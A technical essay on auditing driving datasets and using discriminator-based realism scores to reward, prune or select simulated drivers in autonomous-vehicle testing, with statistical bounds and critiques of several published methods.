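Some of the driving in the Waymo data may not be human. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) reports that most other datasets, including Waymo's, mix manual and automated driving by the recording car. A discriminator trained with the recording car's track as an expert trajectory could learn to score a computer's driving as human. Training only on the surrounding vehicles largely avoids this problem.

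For nuPlan, Karnchanachari and colleagues used only human drivers, but left out driving at night and in heavy rain because these conditions would have degraded the automatic labelling. Their labels include a class for generic objects, which could cover a pallet, whereas the Waymo dataset's object types are vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. An auditor should also measure the released files instead of relying on announcements. For example, the 1,500 hours that Caesar, Kabzan and colleagues (2021) gave in *nuPlan* was the size of the planned dataset.

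Hours of driving alone are a poor measure of coverage. Lyft Level 5, another dataset that Ettinger and colleagues list, has 1,118 hours of driving on just 10 km of road. *An interactive enhanced driving dataset for autonomous driving* (2026) finds that even the large datasets consist mostly of straight driving and safe following, and contain few examples of forced merges on congested ramps or yielding to emergency vehicles.

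### How many crashes to expect

American crash statistics give a rough idea of how many crashes to expect in recordings of this size. *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), from the federal road-safety regulator NHTSA, puts police-reported crashes at 6.18 million over 3.29 trillion vehicle-miles, or 1.88 per million miles. Many crashes involve two or more vehicles, so the rate for any one car is higher. A National Safety Council (NSC) summary lists 10.9 million vehicles in those crashes, or 3.3 per million miles. NSC's own estimates, which include unreported crashes, are about twice as high, at 13.1 million crashes and 23.3 million vehicles.

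To convert hours into miles, the table uses an assumed average speed of 20 mph for every dataset except NGSIM, whose vehicles averaged about 18 mph (5,071 km in 174 hours of combined driving). The estimates for NGSIM and INTERACTION include every vehicle on camera, while those for Waymo and nuPlan include only the recording car.

| Dataset | Miles driven | Expected police-reported crashes | Expected crashes including unreported ones |
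|---|---|---|---|
| NGSIM (motorways) | 3,200 | 0.006 | 0.01 |
| INTERACTION | 4,400 | 0.008 | 0.02 |
| Waymo Open Motion | 11,500 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| nuPlan | 25,600 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

On average, a car has one police-reported crash about every 300,000 miles. Driving that far at 20 mph takes 15,000 hours, nearly twelve times the length of the nuPlan dataset. The recording cars also capture crashes between other vehicles, which raises the expected number of crashes in the recordings. The Waymo dataset has 7.64 million tracks averaging 7 seconds each, or about 14,900 hours in total. If every track were a car moving at 20 mph, the dataset should contain about one crash, including unreported ones. The actual expected number is lower because many tracks belong to pedestrians.

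These are order-of-magnitude estimates. The national rate averages over very different roads, and doubling the assumed speed doubles the result. The estimates can be far off. The table predicts 0.02 collisions for INTERACTION, but Zhan and colleagues, who chose difficult sites and rush hours, found one slight collision. It happened at a busy American junction where they also recorded a driver swerving to avoid a car that had turned across the road. For someone who needs examples of conflict, a few hours at such a junction may be more useful than hundreds of hours of ordinary driving.

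The auditor also needs a definition of conflict. Zhan and colleagues count 13,375 interacting pairs of vehicles, but their criteria include pairs due to reach a shared point within three seconds of each other, so the count includes a lot of ordinary giving way. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) note in *Simulating the Unseen* that researchers disagree on how short the time to collision must be to count as dangerous, and that many encounters with a time to collision below 1.5 seconds end safely. Counts at several thresholds are therefore more useful than a single total of "critical" events.

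### Why dangerous moments are missing or end well

Crashes are rare, and people who record driving data have fewer than most drivers. Karnchanachari and colleagues told their drivers to drive naturally and safely, and a driver who is trying to be safe backs out of conflicts early. The recording car can also change how others drive. Krajewski and colleagues point out that people may recognise a test vehicle by its sensors, whereas a drone 100 metres up is hardly visible from the road.

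Cleaning then removes some of the extreme motion that remains. The raw NGSIM tracks contain impossible accelerations and false collisions, some of them because the tracking software places two cars driving side by side in the same lane. Researchers have to remove these errors, but a filter that deletes every overlap between vehicles would also delete a real collision, and a cap on acceleration would cut off the hardest real braking.

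Krajewski and colleagues and Zhan and colleagues both smooth each vehicle's track using the detections before and after each moment. For highD, a set of German motorway recordings, the method assumes constant acceleration between consecutive frames. Sudden braking breaks that assumption, so smoothing probably lowers its peak and spreads it over a longer time. An auditor can check this by comparing the hardest braking and steering in the raw and smoothed tracks and, where the video is available, watching those events.

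*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) reports that driving records do include risky moments, but what follows them is almost always safe. A model therefore learns what happens after a dangerous moment almost entirely from cases that ended well, which the paper calls survivorship bias. The paper studies models that predict video, and they often predicted a safe outcome when the real footage ended in a crash.

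The same gap affects a discriminator differently, because it scores behaviour rather than predicting outcomes. Suppose a car pulls out in front of 100 drivers: 60 brake in time, 38 swerve around it, and 2 freeze and hit it. Li and colleagues report that people respond in all these ways. If the recordings contain only the 98 who escaped, the ideal score for freezing is 0, and the reward discourages the policy from freezing. An automated vehicle tested in that simulator would meet only drivers who react in time.

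Survivorship bias can also make risky habits look harmless. People tailgate, so a discriminator should score tailgating as human. Tailgating sometimes ends in a crash, but the recordings contain only the times it did not. A policy trained on the score could therefore learn to produce traffic that looks natural, with cars following as closely as people do, but has too few crashes.

More data can fill gaps that are due to chance. If drivers crash in 1% of emergencies, a dataset with 20 emergencies has an 82% chance of containing no crashes, while one with 2,000 should contain about 20 crashes. But if the drivers are professionals who are good at avoiding crashes, even 2,000 emergencies may include none, and more recordings of the same drivers would have the same gap.

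### The curse of rarity

Even when a dangerous event is in the data, a discriminator may learn little from it. Liu and Feng call this problem the curse of rarity. They say it arises because safety-critical events both are very rare and take a great many variables to describe.

The more variables it takes to describe a situation, the more thinly the data are spread over their combinations. Liu and Feng give a standard result that learning a function of d variables to within an error ε can take on the order of (1/ε)^d measurements, if all we know is that the function does not change too abruptly. With an error of 0.1 and only five variables, such as speed, gap, closing speed, lane position and road friction, that is 100,000 measurements. A dataset of 100,000 segments would be just enough if they were spread evenly over all the combinations, but most of them show ordinary driving. The discriminator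 of Kuefler and colleagues had 51 inputs, about ten times as many as in this example.

Rarity also makes training noisy. A network adjusts its weights after each batch by the average of the corrections computed for the individual segments. If hard swerves make up 1 in 100,000 human segments, about 99 out of 100 batches of 1,000 contain none. Those batches still change the weights, which can accidentally shift the score for a swerve.

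Liu and Feng prove that this noise grows as critical events become rarer. If critical events make up 1 in 10^r segments, the variance of the average correction is at least 10^r times what it would be if training ignored every ordinary segment. For the swerve, that is a factor of 100,000. The proof assumes that corrections from ordinary segments cancel out on average, and that the size of a correction does not depend on whether the segment is critical. The first assumption doesn't hold for a discriminator as a whole, because it learns about ordinary driving from ordinary segments, so the exact factor may not apply. Liu and Feng expect the second to hold mainly early in training, but argue that the noise grows with rarity even when the assumptions are only approximately true. They add that safer driving makes the problem worse, because it produces fewer critical events to learn from.

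### What a count of zero means

Suppose an audit finds no hard swerves in n segments. If swerves occur at a rate r and the segments are independent, the probability of finding none is (1 − r)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call the resulting rate a 95% upper bound because, at any higher rate, a sample of this size would contain at least one swerve more than 95% of the time.

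For 100,000 segments, the bound is 0.00003, or about 1 in 33,000. If each segment lasts nine seconds, people could swerve hard once every 83 hours of driving and the dataset could still contain no example. The bound assumes that cleaning the data removes no hard swerves. If cleaning removes nine out of ten, the sample is effectively ten times smaller and the bound rises to 1 in 3,300.

The segments in a driving dataset are rarely independent. According to *MotionLM* (2023), the Waymo dataset divides 103,000 twenty-second scenes into 1.1 million nine-second windows, so the average moment appears in nearly five of them. If none of the windows contained a swerve, treating them as independent would give an upper bound of 1 in 370,000 on the swerve rate. But overlapping windows show largely the same events, and counting scenes instead gives 1 in 34,000. Even that bound is too low if several scenes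 come from the same drive.

The right n depends on what the auditor is looking for. Lane changes vary from driver to driver, so the thousands of vehicles in NGSIM provide useful evidence about them. Weather varies from day to day, and the NGSIM motorway data cover only two days. If a weather condition was absent on both, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 78% on the share of days when it occurs. These bounds apply only to the traffic that the sample represents, so we can't infer from the absence of swerves on a crowded Californian motorway that swerves are rare on a country road at night.

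A single recorded event also leaves the rate very uncertain. One collision among the 40,054 vehicles in INTERACTION suggests a rate of about 1 in 40,000. But assuming the vehicles are independent, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 1.6 million to 1 in 7,200.

### What a near-perfect result guarantees

Developers often want to conclude that a policy is natural because a discriminator can hardly distinguish its driving from human driving. How much this result rules out depends on the total variation distance (TV) between the human segments and the policy's segments. TV is the largest difference, over all possible categories of driving, between how often a category such as hard swerves occurs in the two sets of segments. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common.

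A classifier that gives a yes-or-no answer puts some set of segments, A, on the human side. With equal numbers of human and policy segments, the fraction it gets right is

accuracy = ½ · P_human(A) + ½ · (1 − P_policy(A)) = ½ + ½ · (P_human(A) − P_policy(A))

The best possible classifier chooses A to maximize the difference in the last bracket. That maximum is TV by definition, so the classifier's accuracy is (1 + TV) / 2.

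If the best possible classifier can tell the policy's segments from human ones with only 50.5% accuracy, the total variation distance between them is 0.01, so no category of driving can differ in frequency between the policy and human drivers by more than one percentage point. This is a strong guarantee for common behaviour. But if people swerve hard in 1 of 100,000 segments, the policy could do so in about 1% of its segments, a thousand times as often. The policy could also never swerve or brake hard, provided those manoeuvres make up less than 1% of human driving.

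The ideal score would reveal the excess swerves, because each one would score about 0.001. They barely affect overall accuracy only because 99% of the policy's segments contain no swerves. Averaging the score separately for each manoeuvre is therefore more informative than calculating a single overall accuracy.

The guarantee is weakest for rare situations. If a type of situation makes up a fraction q of both human and policy segments, the frequency of any response within it can differ between the two by as much as TV/q. With a TV of 0.01 and a situation that makes up 1% of driving, this limit is 1, the largest difference possible. An accuracy of 50.5% therefore guarantees nothing about how the policy behaves in situations that make up 1% of driving or less, which probably include most emergencies.

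All this assumes the best possible classifier. A trained network can do no better, so its accuracy gives a lower bound on TV. If a network scores 50.5% on a large set of new segments, TV is at least about 0.01, but it could be 0.3 if the network missed most of the differences. Arora and colleagues showed that this can happen when a network has too little capacity. High accuracy is better evidence, because a score of 70% on new data means that TV is at least 0.4. However, the difference may lie in something trivial, such as the exact zeros that Konstantinidis and colleagues found for stationary cars.

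### Strengthening the guarantee

One improvement is to test each type of situation separately. If the best possible classifier reached only 50.5% accuracy on scenes with an obstacle in the lane, the policy would swerve in those scenes at a rate within one percentage point of the human rate. Measuring accuracy to within half a percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 38,000 independent segments for each type, but if pallets appear in 1 of a million segments, a dataset of 100,000 will probably contain none. Someone also has to define each type in advance. Karnchanachari and colleagues find their 73 types with rules based on properties such as speed and changes of state, so an emergency that fits none of the rules would not get its own category.

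Developers can instead give rare situations more weight in a combined test. If emergencies count for 10% of the weighted segments on both sides, an ideal accuracy of 50.5% limits differences within emergencies to ten percentage points, whereas without the weighting it set no limit. The weights must be the same for human and policy driving, or the score will partly reflect the difference in weights. Weighting adds no information, so it cannot help with situations that have no recorded examples. If 20 recorded emergencies each count 5,000 times, the network may memorise them. Liu and Feng report that rebalancing methods for recognising objects usually handle imbalances of up to about 1,000 to 1, while imbalances in driving data often exceed a million to 1. They also note that the variance of weighted estimates can grow exponentially with the number of variables, which is why most tests that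 rely on such weighting use short scenes with few vehicles.

Collecting more data lowers the 3/n bound and makes accuracy estimates more precise, but detecting a given TV takes roughly 4/TV² test segments, so the amount of data needed rises steeply as TV shrinks. Limiting the excess in hard swerves to the human rate itself, 1 in 100,000, would take about 38 billion segments, half of them human. At nine seconds each, the human segments would total 48 million hours. Even then, the result would hold only if the network were close to the best possible classifier and the recordings included the drivers who failed to avoid a crash.

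## Using the score to reward or filter simulated drivers

The policy described so far is rewarded only for driving like the people in the recordings. A developer who wants difficult tests adds a second reward, such as one for colliding with the vehicle under test. The policy then gets the highest reward for dangerous driving that the prior still scores as humanlike. Optimisation therefore favours both real human behaviour, like the late cut-in, and unrealistic driving that the prior wrongly scores as humanlike.

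### How a second objective finds the prior's errors

Let p be the probability the prior gives to each manoeuvre and q the probability with which the adversarial driver performs it. A common way to combine the two aims is to maximise

E_q[danger] − τ · KL(q ‖ p)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(q/p) over the manoeuvres the adversary performs. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and τ sets how much a departure from the prior costs. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* gives the solution:

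q(m) = p(m) · exp(danger(m) / τ) / Z

The adversary multiplies each of the prior's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with danger. Z is a constant that makes the resulting probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose the prior gives a late cut-in a probability of 1 in 100 and, through an extrapolation error, gives a sideways jump that no car could perform a probability of 1 in a million. The cut-in has a danger score of 0.5 and the jump has a score of 1. With τ = 0.1, the adversary still chooses the cut-in 67 times as often as the jump. With τ = 0.05, it chooses the jump about twice as often, even though an error of 1 in a million would hardly change a classifier's accuracy on ordinary driving.

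The opposite error can't be corrected. If the prior gives zero probability to a swerve because nobody recorded one, multiplying that probability by any factor for danger still gives zero.

The problem can get worse during training if the vehicle under test is also learning. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization* notes that as the tested driver improves, its remaining weaknesses shift to situations to which the prior assigns negligible probability. The adversary then relies increasingly on the prior's estimates for driving that rarely appears in the recordings.

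### Freezing the prior or retraining it

One remedy is to keep retraining the discriminator on the adversary's latest driving. If the adversary starts jumping sideways, jumps will be common in its segments and absent from the recordings, so the retrained discriminator will score them lower. With an ideal discriminator, the reward log D − log(1 − D) averages −KL(policy ‖ human) over the policy's driving. Adding a reward for danger then gives the same solution as above, but with true human frequencies in place of the prior's, so an impossible jump keeps a probability of zero.

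In practice, a discriminator learns what human driving looks like only from the recordings. An adversary in training constantly produces near-collisions, which are rare in the recordings, so the discriminator can easily learn to treat closeness to another car as a sign of artificial driving. If no recorded segment contains a hard swerve, retraining removes swerves along with jumps.

Freezing the prior makes training steadier, but its errors go uncorrected, so the adversary can exploit them. If the prior is a discriminator, it also has not been trained on an adversary's driving.

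Developers can also discard the discriminator, freeze the policy it helped to train, and use that policy to score drivers. The policy gives the probability of each action in a given situation, so the score does not depend on how often the simulator presents that situation. But the probabilities are only as good as the policy's imitation of human driving, and the policy may have to produce them for situations that were absent from its training.

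### An adversary trained to stay close to a GAIL driver

Hao and colleagues chose this last option. They used the US Highway 101 recordings from NGSIM and one junction from INTERACTION, and built their adversary in three stages.

The researchers began with two rule-based traffic models. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap ahead, and MOBIL decides when to change lanes. To fit the rules, they kept 5,034 of 20,443 car-following cases from NGSIM and 127 of 8,603 from INTERACTION. Their filters included removing short cases, accelerations above 8 m/s² and gaps below 0.1 metres. They also cut the first and last five seconds of each case, which would leave nothing of a case lasting ten seconds or less and may explain why so few cases from the INTERACTION junction remained.

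The fitted IDM driver prefers a speed of 10 m/s and a gap of half a second to the car in front. In the final tests, rule-based drivers control the surrounding traffic and stand in for the automated vehicle. The collision rates therefore come from attacks on a simple driver model that follows very closely, and a real automated vehicle might do much better or worse.

Hao and colleagues then trained a GAIL driver to serve as the human driving prior. They took demonstrations from vehicles that changed lanes in NGSIM and from randomly chosen vehicles in INTERACTION, and dropped any run that ended early in a collision or off the road. This step is separate from the filtering for the rule-based models, and it matters more for naturalness because it leaves the GAIL driver without human examples of the moments before an impact, in which the adversary spends much of its time.

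The GAIL driver also trained among cars that replayed their recorded paths without reacting to it, whereas the adversary drives among cars that react. Its input describes the ten nearest vehicles by their position, speed and steering relative to its own. If there are fewer than ten, zeros fill the empty places, so a missing neighbour looks the same as a vehicle with exactly the same position, speed and steering as the driver's own.

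The evidence that the GAIL driver is a good prior is thin. Hao and colleagues chose the version from the 200th training episode because the average run length had levelled off by then. But their reward for the GAIL driver, −log(1 − D) with 1 meaning human, favours long runs in any case. They also report that the discriminator's loss settled at 0.5 and conclude that the discriminator could no longer tell human driving from simulated driving. Under the usual logarithmic formula, however, a discriminator that outputs 0.5 for everything has a loss of 0.69 per example. A loss of 0.5 would mean that the discriminator could still partly tell them apart, unless the plot uses another formula.

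### The reward for naturalness

In the last stage, Hao and colleagues trained the adversary by reinforcement learning. Part of its reward rises from 0 towards 1 as it closes the initial distance to the tested car. A collision with that car adds 1, and a collision with any other vehicle subtracts 1.

Their text credits the discriminator with preserving naturalness by penalising departures from the recorded trajectories. The discriminator does this only while the GAIL driver is training. The adversary's naturalness reward is

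R_nat = (M − KL(GAIL driver ‖ adversary)) / M, limited to the range 0 to 1

where M = 25 is roughly the divergence at the start of the adversary's training. R_nat is close to 0 for an untrained network and 1 for an exact copy of the GAIL driver's choice of actions. If the GAIL driver imitates people badly in some situation, the adversary earns the full reward there for imitating them equally badly.

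The order of the two distributions in the KL divergence also matters. Hao and colleagues average over the GAIL driver's actions, so the adversary is penalized mainly for neglecting actions the GAIL driver would take and only slightly for adding others. Both drivers choose each action from a normal distribution. Suppose their steering distributions are identical, and the adversary's acceleration distribution has the same mean as the GAIL driver's but ten times the standard deviation. The divergence is then ln 10 + 1/200 − 1/2, or about 1.8, and R_nat is still 0.93. With the order reversed, the divergence would be about 47 and R_nat would be 0.

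Hao and colleagues multiply R_nat by 0.02 before adding it to the danger reward. The most unnatural action therefore lowers the adversary's reward by 0.02. If the adversary starts 25 metres from the tested car, it can make up that loss by moving half a metre closer. A collision adds as much reward as 50 steps of perfectly natural driving. Such a small term can still affect which of several equally dangerous manoeuvres the adversary chooses, which may be how it had the effects they report. They give no results for other weights.

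### What the adversary did

Hao and colleagues compared their adversary with a baseline trained on danger alone, in 2,000 simulations. The adversary hit the tested car in 42.17% of runs with the prior and 62.84% without it. Collisions with other vehicles occurred in 5.79% of runs with the prior and 9.09% without it. The average naturalness reward on NGSIM was 0.81 with the prior and 0.25 without it.

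The two naturalness figures are weak evidence of resemblance to people, because the measure is the reward that one adversary trained on and the other did not. The result confirms that training worked, but it would be the same if the GAIL driver were a poor imitation. Even taken at face value, 0.81 leaves a sizeable difference. It corresponds to a divergence of 4.75, the same as between two equally wide bell curves with centres about three standard deviations apart.

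The range of the adversary's actions is a better check because it does not depend on the reward. Hao and colleagues limited the GAIL driver to accelerations between −5 and 3 m/s² and steering angles of up to 1.05 radians in either direction, but they put no limits on the adversary's actions.

| Driver | Acceleration (m/s²) | Steering (radians) |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based traffic | −3.09 to 2.08 | −0.73 to 0.72 |
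| Adversary with prior | −4.94 to 6.25 | −1.64 to 1.58 |
| Adversary without prior | −6.69 to 10.58 | −3.38 to 3.15 |

The prior narrowed both ranges considerably, but the adversary still accelerated at twice the GAIL driver's limit and steered more than 1.5 times as far. A fast car can accelerate at 6.25 m/s². A steering angle of 1.64 radians is 94 degrees, and if it refers to the front wheels, as in the usual simplified model of a car, no ordinary car can do it. The naturalness reward did not prevent a steering angle that a fixed limit would have ruled out.

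### The 44% gain

Hao and colleagues summarise their results as a 44% gain in efficiency. Efficiency here is a weighted sum of naturalness and adversariality, their name for the average danger reward, and doesn't measure speed or the amount of computation. Their published totals can be reproduced by rescaling adversariality from the range −1 to 1 to the range 0 to 1, then giving both parts equal weight.

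| Data and adversary | Naturalness | Adversariality | Rescaled adversariality | Average of naturalness and rescaled adversariality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NGSIM, with prior | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.770 |
| NGSIM, without prior | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.535 |
| INTERACTION, with prior | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.765 |
| INTERACTION, without prior | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.755 |

The gain is 44% on NGSIM (from 0.535 to 0.770) and 1% on INTERACTION (from 0.755 to 0.765). Hao and colleagues attribute the small gain on INTERACTION to the junction, where cars move more slowly and have fewer lanes, so even an adversary without a prior has less room to behave strangely.

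The junction result also depends on the rescaling, which halves every difference in adversariality. Without the rescaling, the prior lowers the average on INTERACTION from 0.730 to 0.645, a loss of 12%, while the gain on NGSIM hardly changes, at 43%. In both datasets the prior made the adversary less dangerous and raised a naturalness measure that only one of the two adversaries was trained to raise. Whether that is an overall gain depends on how much a tester values danger relative to naturalness.

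The types of collision are the strongest evidence for the method. Hao and colleagues automatically grouped the collisions by the two cars' relative position, speed and steering, and matched the groups to ten types. They considered three of these counter-intuitive: rear-to-rear impacts, T-shaped impacts and rear impacts at extremely high speed. The adversary with the prior produced none of the three, while the baseline produced them all. The reward contains no term for the type of collision, so the adversary could not have trained directly on this measure.

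The prior therefore removed some absurd crashes. The crash types describe only the moment of impact, though, and a car can reach an ordinary rear-end collision through steering that no person would attempt. Hao and colleagues also chose the types themselves, and T-shaped impacts are common at real junctions, so comparing the simulated crashes with real ones would be a stronger test.

### Pruning unlikely traffic

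A developer can also use the score as a filter, discarding simulated driving that looks artificial. The filter can select only from driving the policy generates, which limits how far it can exploit an error in the score.

*Symphony* (Igl, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a filter for simulated drivers built at Waymo. The program runs 16 versions, or branches, of the same traffic scene in parallel, and a discriminator scores the simulated drivers at every step. Every two seconds, the program deletes the worst half of the branches and copies the rest to get back to 16. It judges each driver by its least human-looking moment since the last deletion, so one strange instant can eliminate an otherwise realistic branch.

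Each pruning can at most double a behaviour's share, so after four prunings, eight seconds into a run, the share can be at most 16 times larger. The exponential factor in the adversary's solution has no such limit. But a share can fall to zero at the first pruning. Igl and colleagues also train the policy on the surviving branches, so the effects of pruning can accumulate. They retrain the discriminator on the same branches, which can help it correct errors that pruning has amplified.

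They tested the method on Waymo's own recordings and on the Waymo Open Motion data. In most tests the program controlled two vehicles for ten seconds while the others replayed their recorded paths. The table gives results for policies trained by behaviour cloning and by a version of GAIL that calculates directly how the policy's actions affect the score. Route mismatch compares how often simulated and recorded cars take each bend at forks and junctions, and is 0 when the frequencies match.

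| Method | Runs with a collision, Waymo's own data | Route mismatch (×1,000), Waymo's own data | Runs with a collision, Open Motion | Route mismatch (×1,000), Open Motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed recordings | 0.99% | – | 3.04% | – |
| Cloning | 16.65% | 2.82 | 24.65% | 1.32 |
| Cloning with pruning | 1.84% | 5.28 | 4.94% | 5.84 |
| Cloning with pruning and route goals | 1.80% | 1.24 | 4.86% | 2.82 |
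| GAIL | 5.34% | 1.88 | 9.48% | 4.14 |
| GAIL with pruning | 2.97% | 4.14 | 4.36% | 5.42 |
| GAIL with pruning and route goals | 2.40% | 2.35 | 4.89% | 2.80 |

The collisions in 1% or 3% of the replayed recordings were not real crashes. Igl and colleagues attribute them to errors in detecting distant objects and to the use of simple boxes for vehicle shapes. Pruning removed most of the collisions above this baseline. This is better evidence than the naturalness reward of Hao and colleagues, because a collision count does not come from the discriminator. But the count measures only one aspect of realism, and Igl and colleagues also used collisions and time off the road to choose which version of each policy to test.

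Pruning made the mix of routes less realistic. With cloned policies, right turns became too rare. Igl and colleagues call this mode collapse, in which only the behaviours that are easiest to simulate remain. Turning right is normal human driving, but pruning can still remove it if the policy performs it slightly less convincingly than driving straight.

Small differences in survival rates compound because pruning repeats. In an invented example, right turns make up 20% of the branches, and each has a 40% chance of surviving a pruning, compared with 50% for the average branch. Each pruning multiplies their share by 0.8, so it falls to about 8% after four. If a hard swerve had only a 10% chance of surviving, four prunings would reduce its share to 0.16% of what it was. An emergency manoeuvre is more exposed to pruning than a right turn because the discriminator has few recorded examples of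 it, the policy has had little training on it, and a single bad moment is enough to eliminate the branch.

Igl and colleagues counter the loss of routes with route goals. At the start of each run, a separate network trained on the recorded routes chooses a sequence of lanes for each controlled car. The discriminator does not influence this choice. Branches of a run share the same goal, so the discriminator compares right turns only with other right turns. With cloned policies, the goals more than reversed the loss on Waymo's own data and reversed part of it on the Open Motion data, where the measurements were noisier.

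Adding goals can make simulated drivers less safe. When Igl and colleagues extended the runs to 20 seconds on Waymo's own data, adding goals to cloning and pruning raised collisions from 6.05% to 7.76%. Goals also preserve only the kinds of variety they describe. A driver who brakes behind a pallet and one who hits it can follow the same lanes, so the two branches still compete and pruning can remove either one. Using goals to preserve both responses would require a separate goal for each and enough recorded emergencies to learn how often people choose each response.

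Pruning also favours staying close to the recording, because most of the surrounding cars replay their recorded paths. Igl and colleagues acknowledge that pruning lets information about the recorded future influence the simulation, but they accept this because they want to simulate a known scene realistically and don't need to predict an unknown one. This is a larger drawback for someone who wants to see what would happen if the automated vehicle did something new.

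### A discriminator that selects but does not reward

*DRIFT* (Yu, Liwang and colleagues, 2026) uses a discriminator to help choose actions in simulations that mix human-driven and automated vehicles. At each decision, a diffusion model, which generates control sequences by gradually removing noise, proposes five candidates for each vehicle it controls. A feasibility filter drops those that break limits on speed, control or lane use, or come too close to other vehicles. The program then chooses the candidate with the best total score, which rewards efficiency and realism, as rated by the discriminator, and penalises risk and difficulty of execution.

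Yu and colleagues train the discriminator against a fixed generator and freeze the discriminator when the simulation starts. They never use its score to reward the generator, so the generator does not learn to exploit the discriminator's errors. Choosing one of five candidates can still favour behaviour that the discriminator scores too highly, but it can make a given kind of behaviour at most five times as common at each decision.

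Selection gets stronger as the program chooses from more candidates. In a motorway merge where every vehicle was automated, the share of time steps with less than two seconds to a collision rose from 0.59% with one candidate to 1.14% with three, 2.50% with five and 3.31% with ten. This would be expected if a larger choice gave the program more opportunities to find candidates that its score overrates. With 80% automated vehicles, however, the share fell from 2.07% with one candidate to 0.01% with ten. The total score also has several parts, so the discriminator may not be responsible for the increase in the fully automated case.

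In an emergency, the discriminator may have no influence. If every candidate fails the feasibility filter, the program picks the least risky executable one, regardless of realism. If none is executable, the simulator's own collision-avoidance rules take over. The filter also excludes driving with small safety margins before the discriminator's score is used, even though people do tailgate and cut in.

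Yu and colleagues train the discriminator separately from the generator, but they provide little independent evidence that the discriminator's choices are realistic. Their main results cover speed, throughput and safety, none of which compares the simulated traffic with recorded driving. When they removed both the discriminator and the extra training weight on risky candidates, throughput in the merge fell from 1,377 to 1,239 vehicles an hour, but the experiment cannot show how much each removal contributed.

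Choosing by realism alone made the hardest braking 7.7 m/s² more severe on a figure-eight road and 3.3 m/s² more severe in the merge. Removing the feasibility filter in the merge made it 28.3 m/s² more severe, so the filter's explicit limits seem to have done more than the realism score to prevent extreme braking there.

Even the full system recorded a deceleration of 97.4 m/s² in the merge, about ten times what ordinary tyres can achieve on a dry road. IDM reached the same value, so the simulator may be the cause. The discriminator scores each candidate plan before the simulator executes it, so a plausible plan can still result in physically impossible motion.

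### An adversary held near a frozen traffic model

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization* describes ADV-0, a method that trains an adversary and the driver under test together. Its prior is a frozen generator of vehicle trajectories trained on the Waymo Open Motion data, and the method uses no discriminator.

In each scene, the adversary generates several trajectories, and the program estimates how much reward the tested driver would receive against each. It then updates the adversary to favour the trajectories that give the driver less reward. The same update penalises divergence from the frozen generator, so the adversary approaches the solution given earlier, in which the prior's probabilities are weighted by danger. The divergence is averaged over the adversary's own trajectories, so unlike the reward of Hao and colleagues, it heavily penalises any trajectory to which the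 prior assigns almost no probability.

Training moved the adversary towards trajectories with lower probability under the prior, as intended. Compared with choosing dangerous trajectories from the original generator, it raised the share of scenes with a critically short time to collision from 54% to 69%. The share in rare groups of trajectories rose from 14% to 25%. However, a low probability cannot distinguish a rare human manoeuvre from an artificial one. The paper reports that a separate realism penalty stayed comparable, but the constraint that keeps the adversary plausible is still the prior it trained against.

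The paper also derives a lower bound on the tested driver's performance in real traffic:

J_real ≥ J_adversary − (√2 · γ · V_max / (1 − γ)) · √KL

J is the average total reward, V_max is the largest value it can take, γ is the discount factor, and KL is the divergence of the adversary from the frozen generator. The proof assumes that the generator closely approximates real traffic, including its rare events. The paper calls this a strong assumption and excludes events that the generator cannot produce. If people respond to a pallet in ways the generator cannot produce, the bound does not cover those responses.

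The bound is also very loose. With γ = 0.99, the amount subtracted is about 140 · V_max · √KL. At a divergence of 0.0002, this amount is twice the largest possible reward, so the bound rules out no outcome. The bound explains why the method keeps the adversary close to the prior, but it can't be used to certify a driver.

The experiments on real scenes are more informative. They used rare and dangerous scenes selected from the Waymo recordings to test drivers trained in different ways. The adversary was evidently useful for training. With reactive traffic, drivers trained with ADV-0 had near-misses in 63% of these scenes, compared with 90% for drivers trained only on replayed traffic. In ordinary replayed scenes, the ADV-0 drivers had a crash rate of 16%, compared with 21% for the drivers trained only on replayed traffic.

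That does not mean its behaviour was human, because a driver can learn caution from an opponent that does not behave like a person. This may not matter to a developer who wants a safer driver, but a tester who wants to know how often a vehicle would fail in real traffic needs opponents that behave as people do, and these experiments do not measure whether they do. The selected scenes also come from the same dataset as the generator's training data, so they do not show how the prior behaves in situations unlike those it was trained on.

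## Testing the score on unfamiliar driving

Errors in a discriminator's score are hardest to find in driving that resembles neither the recordings nor the policy's rollouts, so a test has to include it deliberately. Setting aside a random tenth of the recordings doesn't provide such driving. The nine-second windows in the Waymo dataset overlap, so a random split can put the start of a swerve in the training data and its end in the test data. Even without overlap, the same drivers, junctions and kinds of situation appear in both sets.

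### Assembling the test

A tester can leave whole categories out of the training data, such as every vehicle at one junction, every segment from one group of drivers, or every scene with an object in the lane. Leaving out one kind of category at a time helps to locate a fault. If a discriminator accepts new drivers at familiar junctions but rejects ordinary driving at a new junction, it has probably learned details of the road layout.

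Ordinary recordings contain few emergencies, so the tester has to add some from elsewhere, along with driving that no person would produce.

| Test group | Possible source | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| New drivers | Vehicles left out of training | Accept |
| New places | Sites left out of training | Accept |
| New situation types | All scenes of one type, left out of training | Accept |
| Rare manoeuvres | Real emergency swerves, tight merges, U-turns | Accept |
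| Near-crashes and crashes | Real incidents, including late reactions | Accept |
| Misplaced manoeuvres | A real manoeuvre moved to a scene where nobody would make it | Reject |
| Impossible motion | Recordings altered to break physical limits | Reject |

Errors in the first five groups are false rejections, and errors in the last two are false acceptances. The discriminator should accept crashes because people do crash, so a developer who wants to discourage crashes needs a separate measure of safety.

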